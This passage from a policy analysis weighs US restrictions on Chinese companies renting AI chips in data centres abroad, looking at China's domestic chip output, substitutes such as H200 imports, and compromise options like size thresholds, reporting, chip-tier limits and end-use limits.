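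### Chinese chips as a substitute

Opponents warn that restricting rentals will lead both Chinese companies and host countries to buy Chinese chips. Whether this happens soon depends on how many chips China can make.

In mid-2025 China's domestic supply of AI chips was still inadequate. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Huawei aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips that year. Even if all of them had been the faster 910C model, they would have been equivalent to only about 300,000 Nvidia H100s. Fewer than half of the chips made by SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, worked, compared with about 90 per cent at TSMC. Developers also complained that Huawei's software was unstable and poorly documented.

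Evidence from 2026 points the same way. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January licensing policy could let China buy just under 1 million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that its own factories would make in 2026. Chinese output would then be below 500,000 H100e, since the H200 has the same peak speed as the H100. With about 1.2 million H100e already rented, replacing the rentals at that rate would take

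1,200,000 ÷ 500,000 = 2.4 years

or longer, even if no other Chinese customer bought a chip. Pak (2026), in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, interviewed the consultant Paul Triolo, who said that Chinese chip makers had not kept up with demand but that this could change from 2027. Growth in China's production of high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need, could raise output considerably in 2027 and 2028.

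Whether restricting rentals would speed up China's progress toward self-sufficiency is less clear. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that the controls were "great news" for Chinese chip makers because they now have the whole domestic market. But manufacturers that already sell everything they make need better equipment and more memory, which extra customers don't provide. Higher prices would attract investment, but the results would take some years. Beijing was also promoting domestic chips while rentals were legal, and according to Tang and Tran, the offer of H200s did not appear to change that policy. A restriction would therefore probably bring self-sufficiency forward somewhat, but much of the push would happen anyway.

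Chinese companies could also make better use of the chips they have. In 2025 ByteDance and Tencent planned to run finished models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. A company that lost its rented cluster could do more of this, so it would lose less training capacity than the cluster had provided.

The largest substitute now available for rented computing power may be the H200, which is also an American chip. A million H200s would replace most of what is rented, if BIS granted the licences and Beijing allowed the imports. Tang and Tran report that Beijing is approving foreign chips selectively and sometimes requires buyers to purchase Chinese ones too. Losing rentals might persuade Beijing to relax these conditions. A policy that ended rentals but licensed H200s freely would then move the computing power from Malaysia to China, and providers could no longer disconnect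 it.

Host countries have even less chance of switching to Chinese chips soon, so a threat to do so is not very credible for now. Tan says that Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of AI chips to export. CNA's *Malaysia minister retracts remarks on Huawei AI deal amid US-China tech rivalry* reports that in May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would be the first outside China to deploy a class of Huawei's AI chips and servers, then withdrew the remarks a day later. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips there. A week earlier, the US government had warned that using them could violate its export rules. Malaysia may reconsider if China has chips to spare in a few years. Tan expects the region's market for data-centre space to grow much faster than the rest of the world's.

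### Middle positions

Few people in the debate want to ban all Chinese customers from every cloud service, and there are several ways to restrict only some rentals.

**Licensing by size** exempts small tenants. The November rule does this, but its threshold of about 760 H100s is low by earlier standards. National Law Review notes that BIS's guidance of May 2025 directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, which could power roughly 9,450 H100 equivalents, about twelve times as many. Tan suggests that BIS review applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier models, which would allow much larger rentals without review.

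Customers could evade a high threshold by splitting their work. Members of the working group behind Tang and Tran's memo said that if a customer could divide sensitive work among ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower than the run it was meant to catch. That is a reasonable argument for a low threshold, but a low threshold would also cover ordinary businesses. Detecting a split also requires providers to compare accounts and behaviour, which affects the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong.

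**Reporting without refusal** would require providers to identify large customers to the government but let the rentals continue. Egan and Heim's proposal comes close to this, since it would deny service only to companies on the Entity List. This approach suits people who want the option of cutting off access later, because officials would know which customers to cut off. It would not slow developers in the meantime, so it will not satisfy anyone who thinks the computing power itself is the problem.

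**Limits by chip type** would restrict only the newest hardware. Tang and Tran describe a "tiered cloud", with strict checks for chips such as Nvidia's Blackwells and easier access to older ones. An earlier report described the November rule as covering only Blackwell-class chips and newer, according to The Tech Portal, but the final version also counts older advanced chips. Such a limit is easy to apply because a provider always knows which chips it has. It is also easy to get around by renting more of the older chips, since about 23,000 H100s have the same peak speed as 10,000 B200s. The older chips would cost more to run and be harder to use together, but a wealthy tenant could still train on them.

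**Limits by end use** restrict the uses the government fears, such as weapons design, and allow others, such as shopping assistants. BIS broadly took this approach in May 2025, and the exemption for recommender systems keeps a little of it. It is the fairest option in principle but the hardest to enforce, because measuring a chip can't show what a model is for.

Nvidia's own 50 per cent limit, described in Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*, is another compromise. It lets Nvidia show restraint while still selling to providers whose Chinese business is just under half of their total.

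Of these options, licensing by size and reporting work best together. A government could require reports on rentals above a low threshold and licences for those above a higher one. Officials could then see rentals between the two thresholds without having to review an application for each. The scheme would still need help from countries like Malaysia, because a foreign provider with no plans to buy more chips has little reason to report its tenants to the US government.

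### Facts and aims

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Chinese chip production in 2027 will show how quickly domestic chips can replace rented ones. Licence applications may reveal how many of the large tenants have military customers. Intelligence agencies presumably know whether they have learned much from American cloud providers.

Tang and Tran note that the US government has not decided whether it wants to cap China's AI capability, slow its progress or merely shape the conditions of its development. A cap would require tight limits on both rentals and H200 sales, while someone who mainly wants China to depend on American technology would allow both. Trump seemed closer to the second view on the day BIS announced the rule. He said that selling less advanced chips "is a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department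 moves to curb remote access*.

According to the official notice, the restrictions will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. But the rule also covers tenants that only run finished models. Including these tenants makes sense if the aim is to hold back China's AI industry as a whole. If the aim is to prevent dangerous new models, including them burdens providers and tenants for little benefit beyond sparing BIS from having to distinguish training from inference.

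People who agree on the facts and the aim can also disagree about which years matter most. Suppose restricting rentals sets Chinese developers back by a year now but gives China a self-sufficient chip industry in 2033 instead of 2035. Someone who expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive would accept that trade, while someone who expects a long competition would probably refuse it.
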